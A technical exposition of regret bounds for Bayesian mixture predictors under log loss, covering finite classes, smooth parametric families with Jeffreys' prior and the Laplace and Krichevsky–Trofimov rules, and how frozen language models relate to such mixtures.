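# Cumulative prediction-error bounds for finite, parametric and universal Bayesian mixtures

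## Log loss, Bayesian mixtures and total regret

Sequence prediction is the task of assigning a probability to each possible next symbol of a sequence, given the symbols before it. Weather forecasting, file compression and language modelling are examples. Usually nobody knows the process that generates the sequence, but a forecaster may have a list of candidates. A Bayesian mixture averages the forecasts of all the candidates, giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far. Information theorists and statisticians have worked out how much extra loss such a mixture accumulates compared with a forecaster who knows the true process from the start. For a finite list, the extra loss is at most the logarithm of the number of candidates. For a smooth parametric family, it is about half the logarithm of the sequence length per parameter. For the mixture over all programs, which Ray Solomonoff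 proposed in 1964, it is at most the length of the shortest program for the true process. Large language models also predict one symbol at a time and adapt to a prompt while their weights stay fixed, so the same analysis applies to them.

### Sources, weights and log loss

A *source* is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are symbols from a finite alphabet. Given the start of a sequence, a source assigns a probability to each possible next token. A source may be a coin, a Markov chain, or a program that always prints the same text. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* places no structural condition on it. The true source, μ, generates the data. A mixture's *class* is the set of sources it averages over.

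The smallest interesting class contains two coins, which land on "one" with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Someone picks one of the coins and flips it repeatedly, and the forecaster sees the outcomes without knowing which coin was picked. This pair is a convenient running example because Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained a small transformer on it in *Learning Source Structure*.

*Log loss* scores a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that occurred. The loss is measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it has base e, and one bit is 0.693 nats. A forecaster who knows that the coin comes up one with probability 0.8 has a loss of 0.322 bits on a one and 2.322 bits on a zero (0.223 and 1.609 nats), which averages 0.722 bits per flip. No forecaster can have a lower expected loss on this coin, because expected log loss is smallest when the stated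 probabilities are the true ones. Merhav and Feder (1998), in *Universal Prediction*, give two further reasons for using log loss. The logarithm turns a product of conditional probabilities into a sum of losses, and that sum is the ideal length of a compressed file that encodes the sequence with those probabilities.

The *Bayesian mixture* ξ gives a sequence the weighted average of the probabilities that the sources in the class give it:

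ξ(x₁…xₙ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x₁…xₙ), summed over all sources ν in the class.

The *prior weights* w(ν) are positive and add up to 1. For the two coins the natural choice is one half each. To predict the next token, one divides the mixture's probability for the longer sequence by its probability for the shorter one. The result is again an average of the sources' forecasts, this time with *posterior weights*:

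w(ν | x₁…xₙ) = w(ν) · ν(x₁…xₙ) / ξ(x₁…xₙ).

A source gains weight whenever it gave the observed token a higher probability than the mixture did. In the coin example, each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four, and each 0 divides them by four. The mixture initially gives a 1 probability 0.5. After one 1, the 0.8 coin has weight 0.8 and the forecast for another 1 is 0.68. After two 1s, the weight is 0.94 and the forecast is 0.765. A 1 followed by a 0 returns the mixture to its initial weights.

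### The chain rule for regret

*Next-token regret* is the expected extra log loss of a predictor on one token, compared with a predictor that knows μ. *Total regret* is the expected extra log loss over the first n tokens together. The link between them is a single identity. Any distribution over sequences factors into its next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between two such distributions is a sum:

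log [μ(x₁…xₙ) / ξ(x₁…xₙ)] = Σ log [μ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) / ξ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)], for t from 1 to n.

When we take the expectation over sequences from μ, the left side becomes the relative entropy (or Kullback–Leibler divergence) between μ and ξ over n tokens, written Dₙ(μ‖ξ). Each term on the right becomes the next-token regret at position t. The total regret is therefore the relative entropy between two distributions over whole sequences, and it equals the sum of the next-token regrets. No next-token regret can be negative, so the total never falls as the sequence grows.

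For the 0.8 coin, the first flip has a next-token regret of 0.278 bits, the difference between the mixture's 1 bit and the unavoidable 0.722. On the second flip, the regret is 0.052 bits if the first flip was a one and 0.704 bits if it was a zero, because a zero moves the mixture towards the wrong coin. A one is four times as likely as a zero, so the weighted average is 0.182 bits. The third and fourth flips add 0.133 and 0.097 bits, bringing the total to 0.691 bits. The same figures hold for the 0.2 coin by symmetry.

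The identity lets an analyst compute the total log loss from the mixture probability of the whole sequence, without tracking the posterior weights from one position to the next. Ohn (2026), in *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors*, describes this as a telescoping sum. Each step's predictive probability is a ratio of two consecutive sequence probabilities, so when the log losses are added, all the terms between the first and the last cancel.

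### Dominance

The bound on total regret takes two lines. All the terms in the mixture are non-negative, so dropping every term except the one for μ can only make the sum smaller:

ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x₁…xₙ) for every sequence x₁…xₙ.

Hence log [μ(x₁…xₙ) / ξ(x₁…xₙ)] ≤ log (1/w(μ)) for every sequence, and so Dₙ(μ‖ξ) ≤ log (1/w(μ)) for every n.

The first line, *dominance*, requires only that μ is in the class with positive weight. The tokens need not be independent, the source need not be stationary, and the sequence can be any length. Hutter remarks that dominance suffices for nearly all of his convergence and loss bounds, while the formula with posterior weights is mainly useful for understanding how the mixture learns.

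For the two coins, the bound is log₂ 2, or 1 bit, and the total after four flips is 0.691 bits. Rearranging the definition of the posterior weight shows that, on any sequence, the extra loss equals log (1/w) minus the logarithm of one over the posterior weight of μ. The second term is the gap between the extra loss and the bound, and it is large when the data have not yet identified the source. Once the posterior weight of μ is close to 1, the gap is close to zero, so later tokens can add little regret.

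If μ is deterministic, so that it always produces one fixed sequence, then a predictor that uses μ has no log loss, and all of the mixture's log loss is regret. The mixture's probability for that sequence never drops below w(μ), however long the sequence gets. Hutter (2007) uses this fact in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* to give a very short proof that the mixture's probability for the correct next token tends to 1.

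Hutter shows that if the true source is missing from the class, the bound still holds with an added term, the relative entropy between the true source and a nearby source in the class. Little changes when this term has a finite limit, but for independent flips it grows in proportion to the number of flips. Suppose the coin has bias 0.75. The 0.8 coin loses about 0.011 bits per flip against it, so the bound becomes 1 bit plus 0.011n bits. After about a hundred flips, the mismatch adds more to the bound than the choice between the two coins does. A class indexed by real numbers avoids the mismatch, but then no single source has positive weight, and dominance needs a different argument that yields a bound growing with n.

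Merhav and Feder justify restricting attention to mixtures when the length n is fixed. They show that for any predictor, some mixture of the sources in the class has total regret no larger than the predictor's on every source. The mixture may change with n. A forecaster who must use one prior for all lengths can do slightly worse than the best predictor for the class. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) bounds this worst-case disadvantage by a term of order log n and proves that no constant bounds it in general.

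### Three quantities that share the name regret

The literature uses "regret" for at least three different comparisons, and a number for one can be badly wrong for another.

Unless otherwise qualified, total regret means regret against a given true source μ, which is the quantity Dₙ(μ‖ξ) above. It is an expectation over the sequences that μ generates and has one value for each μ.

Regret averaged over the prior is the sum of w(ν) · Dₙ(ν‖ξ) over the class. It equals the mutual information between the source and the data, which is the amount by which n tokens are expected to reduce uncertainty about the source, and it never exceeds the entropy of the prior weights. Merhav and Feder note that, for a given prior, no predictor has a smaller average regret than the mixture with that prior. A low average doesn't rule out a source on which the mixture does poorly. With equal weights on the two coins,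 the average equals the regret on each coin. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the total regret approaches 0.15 bits as n grows if the favoured coin is the true one and 3.32 bits if it is the other, while the average approaches only 0.47 bits.

The regret on an individual sequence against the best source in hindsight is log [max ν(x₁…xₙ) / ξ(x₁…xₙ)], where the maximum is over the sources ν in the class. This definition does not involve a true source. The table shows the regret for two flips and equal prior weights.

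| Flips | Probability under the 0.8 coin | Probability under the mixture | Extra loss against the 0.8 coin (bits) | Regret against the better coin in hindsight (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| 1, 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0.04 | 0.34 | −3.087 | 0.913 |

If the 0.8 coin is the true source μ, two zeros are unlikely, but when they occur, the mixture's loss is more than 3 bits lower than μ's. The mixture's expected extra loss relative to μ is still positive, at 0.461 bits. Regret in hindsight is never less than the extra loss on the same sequence, because the best source in hindsight gives the sequence at least as much probability as μ does. The expected regret in hindsight is 0.621 bits here.

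Dominance also covers this comparison, since the inequality holds for every sequence and every source in the class. With equal weights, the mixture's regret in hindsight is at most 1 bit on any sequence of flips, even one an adversary chose. This is specific to log loss. For other losses, Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* contrasts its own bounds, which hold only in expectation, with those for algorithms that combine expert advice, which hold for every sequence.

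The predictor with the smallest worst-case regret in hindsight is not the mixture but the normalized maximum likelihood predictor, as Fogel and Feder (2025) recall in *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss*. It takes each sequence's highest probability under any source and rescales these numbers to sum to 1. On two flips it has a regret of 0.678 bits on all four sequences, while the mixture's regret ranges from 0 to 0.913 bits. However, it requires knowing n in advance. The choice of comparison can also change the leading term of a result. When the task is to predict a single symbol from an alphabet of m after seeing the others in a sequence of N, Fogel and Feder prove that the best worst-case regret is about (m−1)/N nats for arbitrary sequences, compared with (m−1)/(2N) when a source in the class generates the data. Their formulas for data from a source also divide by N, so their figure for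 n tokens is a per-token average, which must be multiplied by N to get the total.

### From a prompt to a sequence

A language model splits its prompt into tokens and, at every position, computes a probability for each possible next token from the tokens before it. With the weights frozen, these probabilities depend only on the prompt. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that occur gives the model's probability for the whole prompt, Q(x₁…xₙ). A frozen model therefore defines a distribution over sequences, just as ξ does, and the chain rule lets us compare it with any source, such as a coin or a distribution over lists of English words with their French translations. The total in this comparison includes the forecasts at every position in the prompt, although a user normally reads only what comes after it.

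*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) explains why Q should resemble a Bayesian mixture. Suppose that for each training sequence we draw a source at random from a prior and then draw the tokens from that source. Q's expected training loss exceeds that of the mixture ξ by the relative entropy between them, which is zero only when the two agree. A sufficiently expressive network that trains to convergence therefore learns to make the same forecasts as the mixture. This result concerns only the network's outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that the model does not explicitly apply Bayes' rule to a written-down prior, and Feder and Urbanke warn that even close agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior.

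The bounds do not depend on what happens inside the network, because the proof of dominance used only the probabilities of whole sequences. If the model's distribution Q satisfies Q(x₁…xₙ) ≥ c · μ(x₁…xₙ) for every sequence of length n, then its total regret against μ over those n tokens is at most log (1/c). It is hard to show that c is not tiny. A predictor that always gives each side of a coin probability one half satisfies the inequality with c = 2⁻ⁿ, but the resulting bound of n bits is too weak to be useful.

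One way to get a useful c is to compare the model with the mixture. The model's total regret is exactly the regret of ξ plus the expected value of log(ξ/Q) under μ. The first term is at most log(1/w), and the second comes from imperfect training. Ohn proves a result of this kind for algorithms that replace the exact posterior with an approximation at each step. Under his conditions, the extra regret depends on how far the approximation is from the exact posterior throughout the sequence, not just at the last step.

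This argument does not give a guarantee for a commercial language model, for two reasons. First, nobody can write down the class of sources or their prior weights, because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, the training text comes from an unknown and very complex mixture of sources. They add that limited data, limited network capacity, imperfect optimisation and unfamiliar inputs may all keep a real model from reaching the Bayesian ideal. Second, training controls the remainder only on average over the prior. If a source has prior weight 0.001 and the model loses 50 bits more on it than the mixture does, the average training loss per sequence rises by only 0.05 bits. A model's average training loss can therefore be very close to the mixture's while its regret on a rare kind of prompt is still large.

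## Finite classes: at most the logarithm of the class size

If a class M contains |M| sources and each has the same prior weight, then w = 1/|M|, and dominance gives

Dₙ(μ‖ξ) ≤ log |M| for every source μ in M and every n.

The total regret over the whole sequence is at most 1 bit for two sources, about 10 bits for a thousand, and 19.9 bits (13.8 nats) for a million. Doubling the class size adds one bit to the bound. Over 1,000 tokens, the regret for a million sources averages at most 0.02 bits per token.

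The bound holds for every n, with no correction term that becomes small only for long sequences. Haussler and Barron (1992), in *How Well do Bayes Methods Work for On-Line Prediction of {±1} values?*, set out to find bounds of this kind. The bound can still be weak for short sequences. For a million sources and binary tokens, it is about 19.9 bits, so it improves on the n bits of a forecaster who always answers "one half" only when n is at least 20.

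With unequal weights the bound is log (1/w(μ)), which also covers a countably infinite class. The weights of such a class must add up to 1, so they cannot all be equal. For example, source k can be given the weight 1/(k(k+1)). The bound is then 1 bit for the first source and 39.9 bits for the millionth. It is finite for every source but grows without limit as k increases. Hutter interprets log₂ (1/w) as a code length, because each source can be assigned a binary codeword of about that many bits. The forecaster's regret is therefore at most roughly the length of the source's codeword.

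### Where in the sequence the regret falls

The two coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8 show how the regret accumulates. Suppose the 0.8 coin is the true one. The base-2 logarithm of the posterior odds in its favour starts at 0 bits. Each 1 adds 2 bits, and each 0 subtracts 2. After the flips 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 it is 6 bits, or odds of 64 to 1, and the mixture gives another 1 a probability of 0.791. The true coin gives a 1 with probability 0.8, so the logarithm rises by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits per flip on average. This average, the expected evidence per token, is the relative entropy between the two coins for one flip.

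The gap between the bound and the extra loss so far depends only on the posterior weight of μ, and the expected gap is the regret still to come.

| Flips seen | Average evidence for the true coin (bits) | Total regret so far (bits) | Regret still to come (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.278 | 0.722 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 0.691 | 0.309 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.935 | 0.065 |
| 20 | 24 | 0.994 | 0.006 |

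The eleventh flip costs 0.0145 bits and the twenty-first 0.0012.

Calculating from the average evidence understates the mixture's remaining regret. If the odds stood at exactly 12 bits after every run of ten flips, the remaining regret would be 0.00035 bits, almost 200 times smaller than the true figure. The difference comes from unlucky runs. Runs with five or more zeros have a total probability of only 3.3% but account for 86% of the remaining regret.

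The long-run rate therefore depends on a different quantity, the *Chernoff information*. Between two distributions P and Q, it is minus the logarithm of the smallest value that Σ P(x)ˢ Q(x)¹⁻ˢ takes for s between 0 and 1. For the two coins, the smallest value is 0.8, at s = ½, so the Chernoff information is 0.322 bits per flip. Park and Lee (2026) recall in *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems* that when a source from a finite class generates independent, identically distributed tokens, the chance that the best guess of the source is wrong falls exponentially. The exponent is the smallest Chernoff information between any two sources in the class, and the prior does not affect it.

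Wu, Issa and colleagues (2020) prove in *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information* that the remaining regret, averaged over the prior, falls with the same exponent. The regret on the next token is part of the remaining regret, so it falls at least as fast. At this rate, the regret for the coins shrinks to about 0.8 of its value with each flip in the long run, a 9.3-fold drop over ten flips. The table shows a nearly 12-fold drop between the tenth and twentieth flips. Wu and colleagues found that their upper and lower bounds are often far apart at moderate n, so the exponent is a poor guide to the regret at a particular position in a short sequence.

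*Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) gives a cruder limit that doesn't involve an exponent. After n independent tokens, the prior-averaged regret on the next token is no larger than the average regret per token so far, so it is at most log |M| divided by n. After ten flips of the coin, this argument gives a limit of 0.094 bits for the next flip, while the actual regret is 0.0145 bits.

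Without independence, the regret can occur late in the sequence. If two sources make the same predictions for the first 1,000 tokens, the mixture has no regret until they diverge, and it may then incur the full bit on a single token.

### How long identification takes

In a class of |M| equally weighted sources, the true source starts with odds of 1 to |M| − 1 against all the others together, a deficit of about log |M|. If each token supplies D bits of evidence on average against every rival, the deficit disappears after about

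n ≈ log₂ |M| / D tokens.

At 1.2 bits per token, singling out one source among a million takes about 17 tokens. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 requires another 10 bits, or about eight more tokens. The alphabet must have more than two symbols, because 17 binary tokens have only 131,072 possible outcomes, too few to distinguish a million sources.

This rule of thumb gives too small a number if D is the evidence against a typical rival. Suppose each of a million sources has its own fixed, randomly chosen schedule of which coin to flip at each position, the 0.8 coin or the 0.2 coin. Two schedules agree at half the positions on average, so a typical rival loses 0.6 bits per flip, and the rule gives 33 flips. But among a million rivals, some will match the first 33 outcomes well by luck. On average, the rivals assign a sequence about the same probability as a fair coin does, and the evidence against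 a fair coin is only 0.278 bits per flip, so identification takes about 72 flips.

### Deterministic sources and the halving argument

A deterministic source's posterior weight drops to zero once a token contradicts it. Suppose the forecaster always guesses the token with the highest probability under the mixture. If the guess is wrong, the actual token had a probability of at most one half, so the sources that predicted it held at most half of the surviving weight. All the other sources drop out, so each wrong guess at least halves the surviving weight.

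The data never rule out the true source, so the total weight of the remaining sources cannot fall below w(μ). Over an infinite sequence, the forecaster therefore makes at most log₂ (1/w(μ)) errors, or log₂ |M| with equal weights. For a million equally weighted sources, the limit is 19 errors. Hutter derives the same result from log loss, because each wrong guess adds at least 1 bit of loss and the total loss cannot exceed log₂ (1/w(μ)).

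With equal weights and two possible labels, this procedure is the *halving algorithm*, which takes a majority vote among the hypotheses that the data have not yet contradicted. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2024) credits the algorithm's mistake bounds to Littlestone (1988). The paper also notes that a straightforward implementation must list all the surviving hypotheses in every round, so it can require a lot of computation even when it makes few errors.

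No method can guarantee fewer than log₂ |M| errors for every class M. Hutter considers a class of 2ⁿ binary sequences, one for each possible string of n initial symbols. For any fixed guessing rule, one of these sequences has the opposite of the rule's guess at each of the first n positions, so the rule makes n = log₂ |M| errors there. The mixture gives each of the first n symbols probability one half, so its log loss is n bits on every sequence in the class, although on average only half of those n guesses are wrong.

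When the source is noisy, a small regret in log loss does not guarantee few errors, because even a forecaster who knows that a coin has bias 0.8 guesses wrong on a fifth of the flips. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities makes E errors on average, Hutter proves that the mixture's expected number of additional errors is at most 2 ln (1/w) + 2√(E ln (1/w)). This bound grows with E, while the regret in log loss stays below log (1/w) however noisy the source is. He also shows, using coins that follow schedules, that an error bound of this order cannot be improved without further assumptions.

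### When the bound is tight

The prior-averaged regret is the mutual information between the source and the data. It equals the entropy of the prior weights minus the uncertainty about the source that remains after n tokens. The entropy is at most log |M|, which it reaches only if all weights are equal, and the remaining uncertainty is zero only if the data identify the source. The average regret therefore reaches log |M| only if both conditions hold.

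When they do hold, every predictor, Bayesian or not, has a regret of at least nearly log |M| on some source in the class. This follows from a general theorem for independent observations that Haussler and Opper (1996) present in *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions*. By this theorem, the smallest worst-case regret any predictor can achieve equals the largest prior-averaged regret that any choice of prior produces. If n tokens are enough to tell |M| sources apart, equal weights make that average nearly log |M|.

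*Logistic Regression Regret* (2020) adapts a related result from Davisson (1973). If the chance of confusing the sources tends to zero as the sequence grows, then any algorithm's regret on its worst sequence is at least log |M|, up to a factor that tends to 1. This regret comes from not knowing which of the |M| distinguishable sources is the true one.

The data do not always identify which component of a mixture generated them. Feder and Urbanke mix three families of sources, which loses at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, compared with knowing the family. Two of the families can each produce any table of nonzero transition probabilities. The posterior may therefore never concentrate on one of these two, even with unlimited data, and the extra loss then stays below the bound.

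### Near-duplicate sources

Counting sources overstates the prediction error when many of them make the same forecasts. If several sources define the same probability distribution over sequences, the mixture behaves as if the class contained one source with their combined weight. Wu and colleagues merge such sources before stating their theorem.

In Feder and Urbanke's hidden-encoding experiment, counting only distinct predictors lowers the bound on the mixture's extra loss from 44.3 bits to 28. Each of 16 tokens stands for a pair of hidden values, one with two possibilities and one with eight. A table, drawn afresh for each sequence, determines which token stands for which pair. There are about 21 trillion such tables, but renaming the hidden values changes no forecast, so only 259,459,200 distinct cases remain. The extra loss is measured against a predictor that knows the table but must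 still learn the transition probabilities. Feder and Urbanke add that the average extra loss may be lower still.

Sources that are only nearly identical need a small extension of the dominance argument. Instead of keeping only the term for μ in the mixture, keep the terms for a whole group G of sources, with total prior weight W. Because minus the logarithm is a convex function,

Dₙ(μ‖ξ) ≤ log (1/W) + the weighted average of Dₙ(μ‖ν) over the sources ν in G.

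The first term accounts for the prediction error from having to find the group. The second accounts for the error from not knowing which member is the true source, and it is small as long as the members are hard to tell apart from n tokens.

In *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, Poland and Hutter (2004) study a class where the difference is extreme. It contains a fair coin and 2ᴺ − 1 others, with biases 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, each half as far from 0.5 as the one before. For N = 20 there are 1,048,576 coins, and the bound is 20 bits. All but eight of the coins have a bias within 0.001 of 0.5. If the fair coin is the true source, taking these near-duplicates as the group shows that the total regret over a million flips is less than 0.0001 bits. In principle the regret still approaches 20 bits, but only after enough flips to distinguish biases that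 differ by 2 to the power −1,048,576.

The saving depends on which source is true. If the coin has bias 0.75, the near-duplicates together act like one fair coin with almost all of the prior weight. Evidence against a fair coin accumulates at 0.189 bits per flip, so it takes a little over 100 flips to identify the true source, and by then the mixture has lost most of the 20 bits.

Poland and Hutter use the class to compare the mixture with a predictor that uses only the source with the largest posterior weight. When the fair coin is the true source, they prove that this predictor's squared errors add up to at least (2ᴺ − 5)/84, or about 12,500 for N = 20. The mixture's total is at most ln (1/w), or 13.9. The single-source predictor's error at any one position is still small, and most of its total comes very late in the sequence.

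## Smooth parametric families: about half a logarithm per parameter

A coin can have any bias between 0 and 1, so a forecaster who wants to allow for every coin needs a class with uncountably many sources. Such a class cannot give each source a positive weight, because uncountably many positive numbers never add up to 1. Its prior is a density w(θ) instead. The weight of an interval of biases is the area under the density over that interval, and the weight of any single bias is zero. The mixture becomes an integral:

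ξ(x₁…xₙ) = ∫ w(θ) · ν(x₁…xₙ | θ) dθ.

The finite-class bound log (1/w(μ)) is now infinite, but the bound for a group of near-duplicate sources still applies because an interval around the true bias has positive weight. The total regret is at most the logarithm of one over the interval's weight, plus the average relative entropy between the true source and the sources in the interval. Widening the interval decreases the first term and increases the second, so we choose the width that minimizes their sum.

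### Deriving (d/2) log n

*Fisher information*, written J(θ), measures how strongly a source's forecasts depend on its parameter. A forecaster whose parameter is off by a small amount δ has an expected extra loss of about ½Jδ² nats per token. For a coin, J = 1/(θ(1−θ)), which is 4 for a fair coin and 6.25 for the 0.8 coin.

Take an interval of width c/√n centred on the true parameter θ. Its weight is about w(θ) · c/√n, so the first term of the bound is

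½ ln n + ln (1/w(θ)) − ln c.

The mean squared distance from the centre of an interval to its points is one twelfth of the squared width, or c²/(12n) here. The sources in the interval therefore lose Jc²/24 nats on average over n tokens. This second term does not depend on n, so the total is ½ ln n plus a constant.

No other scaling of the width does better. A fixed width makes the second term grow in proportion to n, while a width of 1/n gives the interval so little weight that the first term grows as ln n, twice as fast as necessary. For a fair coin, a uniform prior and 100 flips, the best c is √3, so the interval runs from 0.413 to 0.587. The bound is then about 3.3 bits, compared with the mixture's actual total regret of 2.29 bits.

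With d parameters, the interval becomes a d-dimensional box with sides proportional to 1/√n. Its weight is proportional to n to the power −d/2, and so the regret is

(d/2) ln n + a constant.

Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, explain the growth rate with the same box. Hutter interprets the rate as a description length, because n tokens determine a parameter to an accuracy of about 1/√n, and writing a number to that accuracy takes ½ log₂ n bits. Doubling the sequence length adds half a bit per parameter.

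In general, a better predictor cannot avoid this growth. *Universal Lossless Compression with Unknown Alphabets* cites the result that for independent tokens from a finite alphabet, each unknown probability requires at least ½ log n extra bits.

### The constant term

Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, showed that the total regret is (d/2) log n plus a constant for large n. For independent tokens and a true parameter away from the edge of the parameter space, the full formula is

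Dₙ(μ‖ξ) = (d/2) ln (n/2πe) + ½ ln det J(θ) + ln (1/w(θ)) + a remainder that tends to zero.

With several parameters, J is a d × d matrix, and its determinant is large where small changes in the parameters change the forecasts a lot. Fewer nearby sources then fit the data as well as the true one does, so the regret is higher. A lower prior density at the true parameter also raises the regret, by an amount that does not depend on the length of the sequence. A density ten times lower adds 3.3 bits to the total.

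The formula can be checked exactly for a coin with a uniform prior. Under this mixture, every number of ones from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n+1). Given the number of ones, all orders are equally likely under both the mixture and the true coin, so the regret is log(n+1) minus the entropy of the number of ones under the true coin. For 100 flips of a fair coin, the exact regret is 2.29 bits, and the formula gives 2.27.

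Lattimore and Hutter extend the result, as an upper bound, to sources that are neither independent nor stationary by replacing J with its average over the first n tokens. For a Markov chain with N states, which has N(N−1) free transition probabilities, they obtain (N(N−1)/2) ln (n/2π) plus a constant. A model of English in which each of 27 characters depends only on the previous one has 702 parameters, so each doubling of the text adds 351 bits to the bound. They require the Fisher information to be nonzero in every direction. If it vanishes in some direction, the regret typically still grows logarithmically, unless the sources are completely indistinguishable in that direction.

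Some published versions of the formula have 2π where Clarke and Barron's has 2πe, which makes them larger by d/2 nats, or 0.72 bits per parameter. Lattimore and Hutter's 2π is harmless because their formula is an upper bound, which remains valid when it is d/2 nats too high. Elsewhere, the constant depends on which kind of regret is measured. Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, use 2πe for expected regret against the true source and 2π for regret against the best source in hindsight.

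In a hundred flips of a fair coin, the number of ones usually differs from 50 by several, so a coin whose bias is the observed frequency fits the flips better than the fair coin does. The squared error of the fitted parameter is 1/(nJ) on average, where J is the Fisher information per token. Over n tokens, the fitted parameter's log-likelihood therefore exceeds the true parameter's by an average of n · ½J · 1/(nJ) = ½ nat. With d parameters, the average difference is d/2 nats.

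### Jeffreys' prior and the smallest worst case

The formula suggests a prior. If w(θ) is proportional to the square root of det J(θ), the two terms that depend on θ cancel, and the regret is the same for every source away from the edge. This density is *Jeffreys' prior*. Dividing the square root by its integral over the parameter space, C_J, makes the density integrate to 1, and the expected regret becomes

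(d/2) ln (n/2πe) + ln C_J.

Any other prior has a lower density than Jeffreys' somewhere, and for large n its regret there is higher. Jeffreys' prior also avoids a difficulty with uniform densities that Hutter describes. A density that is uniform in θ is not uniform in √θ, so "equal weight for all coins" depends on whether θ or √θ labels the coins. Jeffreys' prior does not depend on this choice, because the Fisher information changes with the parameter in a way that exactly compensates. Hutter cautions that the prior still depends on the class, and potentially on n.

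For a coin, Jeffreys' density is 1/(π√(θ(1−θ))) and C_J is π. At n = 100 the formula gives 2.93 bits of expected regret and 3.65 bits of regret in hindsight. The exact minimax regret in hindsight is 3.72 bits, which the normalized maximum likelihood predictor achieves. That predictor divides the best-fit probabilities by 13.2 to make them sum to 1, and its regret is the logarithm of this number. One can interpret 13.2 as roughly the number of coin biases distinguishable from 100 flips, so the continuous class behaves like a finite class with about 13 members.

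### Two rules for a coin

A forecaster who simply uses the observed frequency of ones has an infinite loss if the sequence starts with a one and a zero follows later. A mixture never gives either side a probability of zero. With a uniform prior, after k ones in n flips, the probability of another one is

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

This is *Laplace's rule*. It amounts to adding one imaginary flip of each kind to the data. Jeffreys' prior adds half a flip of each kind, which gives the *Krichevsky–Trofimov rule*:

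(k + ½)/(n + 1).

After a single flip that comes up 1, Laplace's rule gives another 1 a probability of 0.667, and Krichevsky and Trofimov's rule gives it 0.75. The order of the flips does not affect either rule's total loss. The table gives the regret against the best coin in hindsight for 100 flips.

| Ones in 100 flips | Laplace (bits) | Krichevsky–Trofimov (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.01 | 3.65 |
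| 80 | 3.33 | 3.65 |
| 100 | 6.66 | 4.15 |

Laplace's rule has lower regret than a mixture with Jeffreys' prior on balanced sequences, but much higher regret when every flip is a one. Its regret is then log₂ (n+1), a whole logarithm for a single parameter. A coin with bias 0.99 would probably have produced a zero within 100 flips, so a run of n ones narrows the bias down to an interval of width about 1/n at the edge, far smaller than 1/√n. The uniform prior behind Laplace's rule gives this interval a weight of 1/n. Jeffreys' density rises steeply towards the edges and gives it about 0.64/√n, which keeps the growth in regret at half a logarithm.

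The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule still has half a bit more regret at the edge than in the middle, and the gap does not close as n grows. Xie and Barron (2000), in *Asymptotic minimax regret for data compression, gambling, and prediction*, showed that for independent tokens a modified Jeffreys prior with some extra weight near the edges achieves the best possible constant. Watanabe, Roos and Myllymäki (2013), in *Achievability of Asymptotic Minimax Regret in Online and Batch Prediction*, found a simpler predictor. It keeps the form of the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule but lets the number of imaginary flips depend on n, so the forecaster must know the length in advance.

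Takeuchi and Barron show that outside the exponential families, which include coins and normal distributions, no mixture of a family's own members achieves the minimax constant in hindsight, whatever the prior. This happens, for example, with the family of blends of two fixed distributions in unknown proportions. The mixtures fall short because the curvature of the log-probability on some sequences differs from the value that the Fisher information predicts. Takeuchi and Barron achieve the constant by giving a little weight to sources just outside the family. The problem does not arise for expected regret, because those sequences have little influence on the average.

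### The regret on the next token

Subtracting the total after n tokens from the total after n + 1 gives (d/2) ln ((n+1)/n), or about

d/(2n) nats.

A direct estimate agrees with that subtraction, which isn't a proof because the remainder in the formula could change from one token to the next. After n tokens, the squared error in a parameter is about 1/(nJ), where J is the Fisher information. The resulting loss on the next token is ½J times that, or 1/(2n) per parameter. J cancels, and the prior no longer matters. For a fair coin after 100 flips, the estimate is 0.0072 bits, and the actual figure for Laplace's rule is 0.0070.

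In a finite class of independent sources, the next-token regret eventually falls exponentially. In a smooth parametric family it falls only as 1/n, because some other sources are always too close to the true one for the data so far to rule out. Laplace's rule is again an exception at the edge, where its next-token regret on an unbroken run of ones is about 1/n nats, twice the usual amount.

Dividing the total by n would give the weaker figure (d/2)(ln n)/n. *Relative Expected Instantaneous Loss Bounds* notes that standard methods for converting a bound on the total into one for a single prediction likewise give bounds of order (ln n)/n. Its direct proofs for normal distributions, coins and linear regression remove the logarithm.

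### Fewer tokens than parameters

These results assume that n is large compared with d. Suppose a source draws words independently from a vocabulary of 50,000, so it has 49,999 free probabilities. For a text of 1,000 words, (d/2) log₂ n is about 249,000 bits. But a forecaster that gives every word the same probability loses only log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits per word, or about 15,600 bits in all, and its regret cannot be larger than its loss.

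Adding the constant term makes the estimate worse. For independent tokens from an alphabet of size m, C_J = π^(m/2)/Γ(m/2). With m = 50,000, this is so small that the full formula gives an expected regret of about −141,000 bits, although expected regret cannot be negative. The derivation fails because the box does not fit in the parameter space. Its sides are about 1/√1000, or 0.03, while the probabilities average 0.00002.

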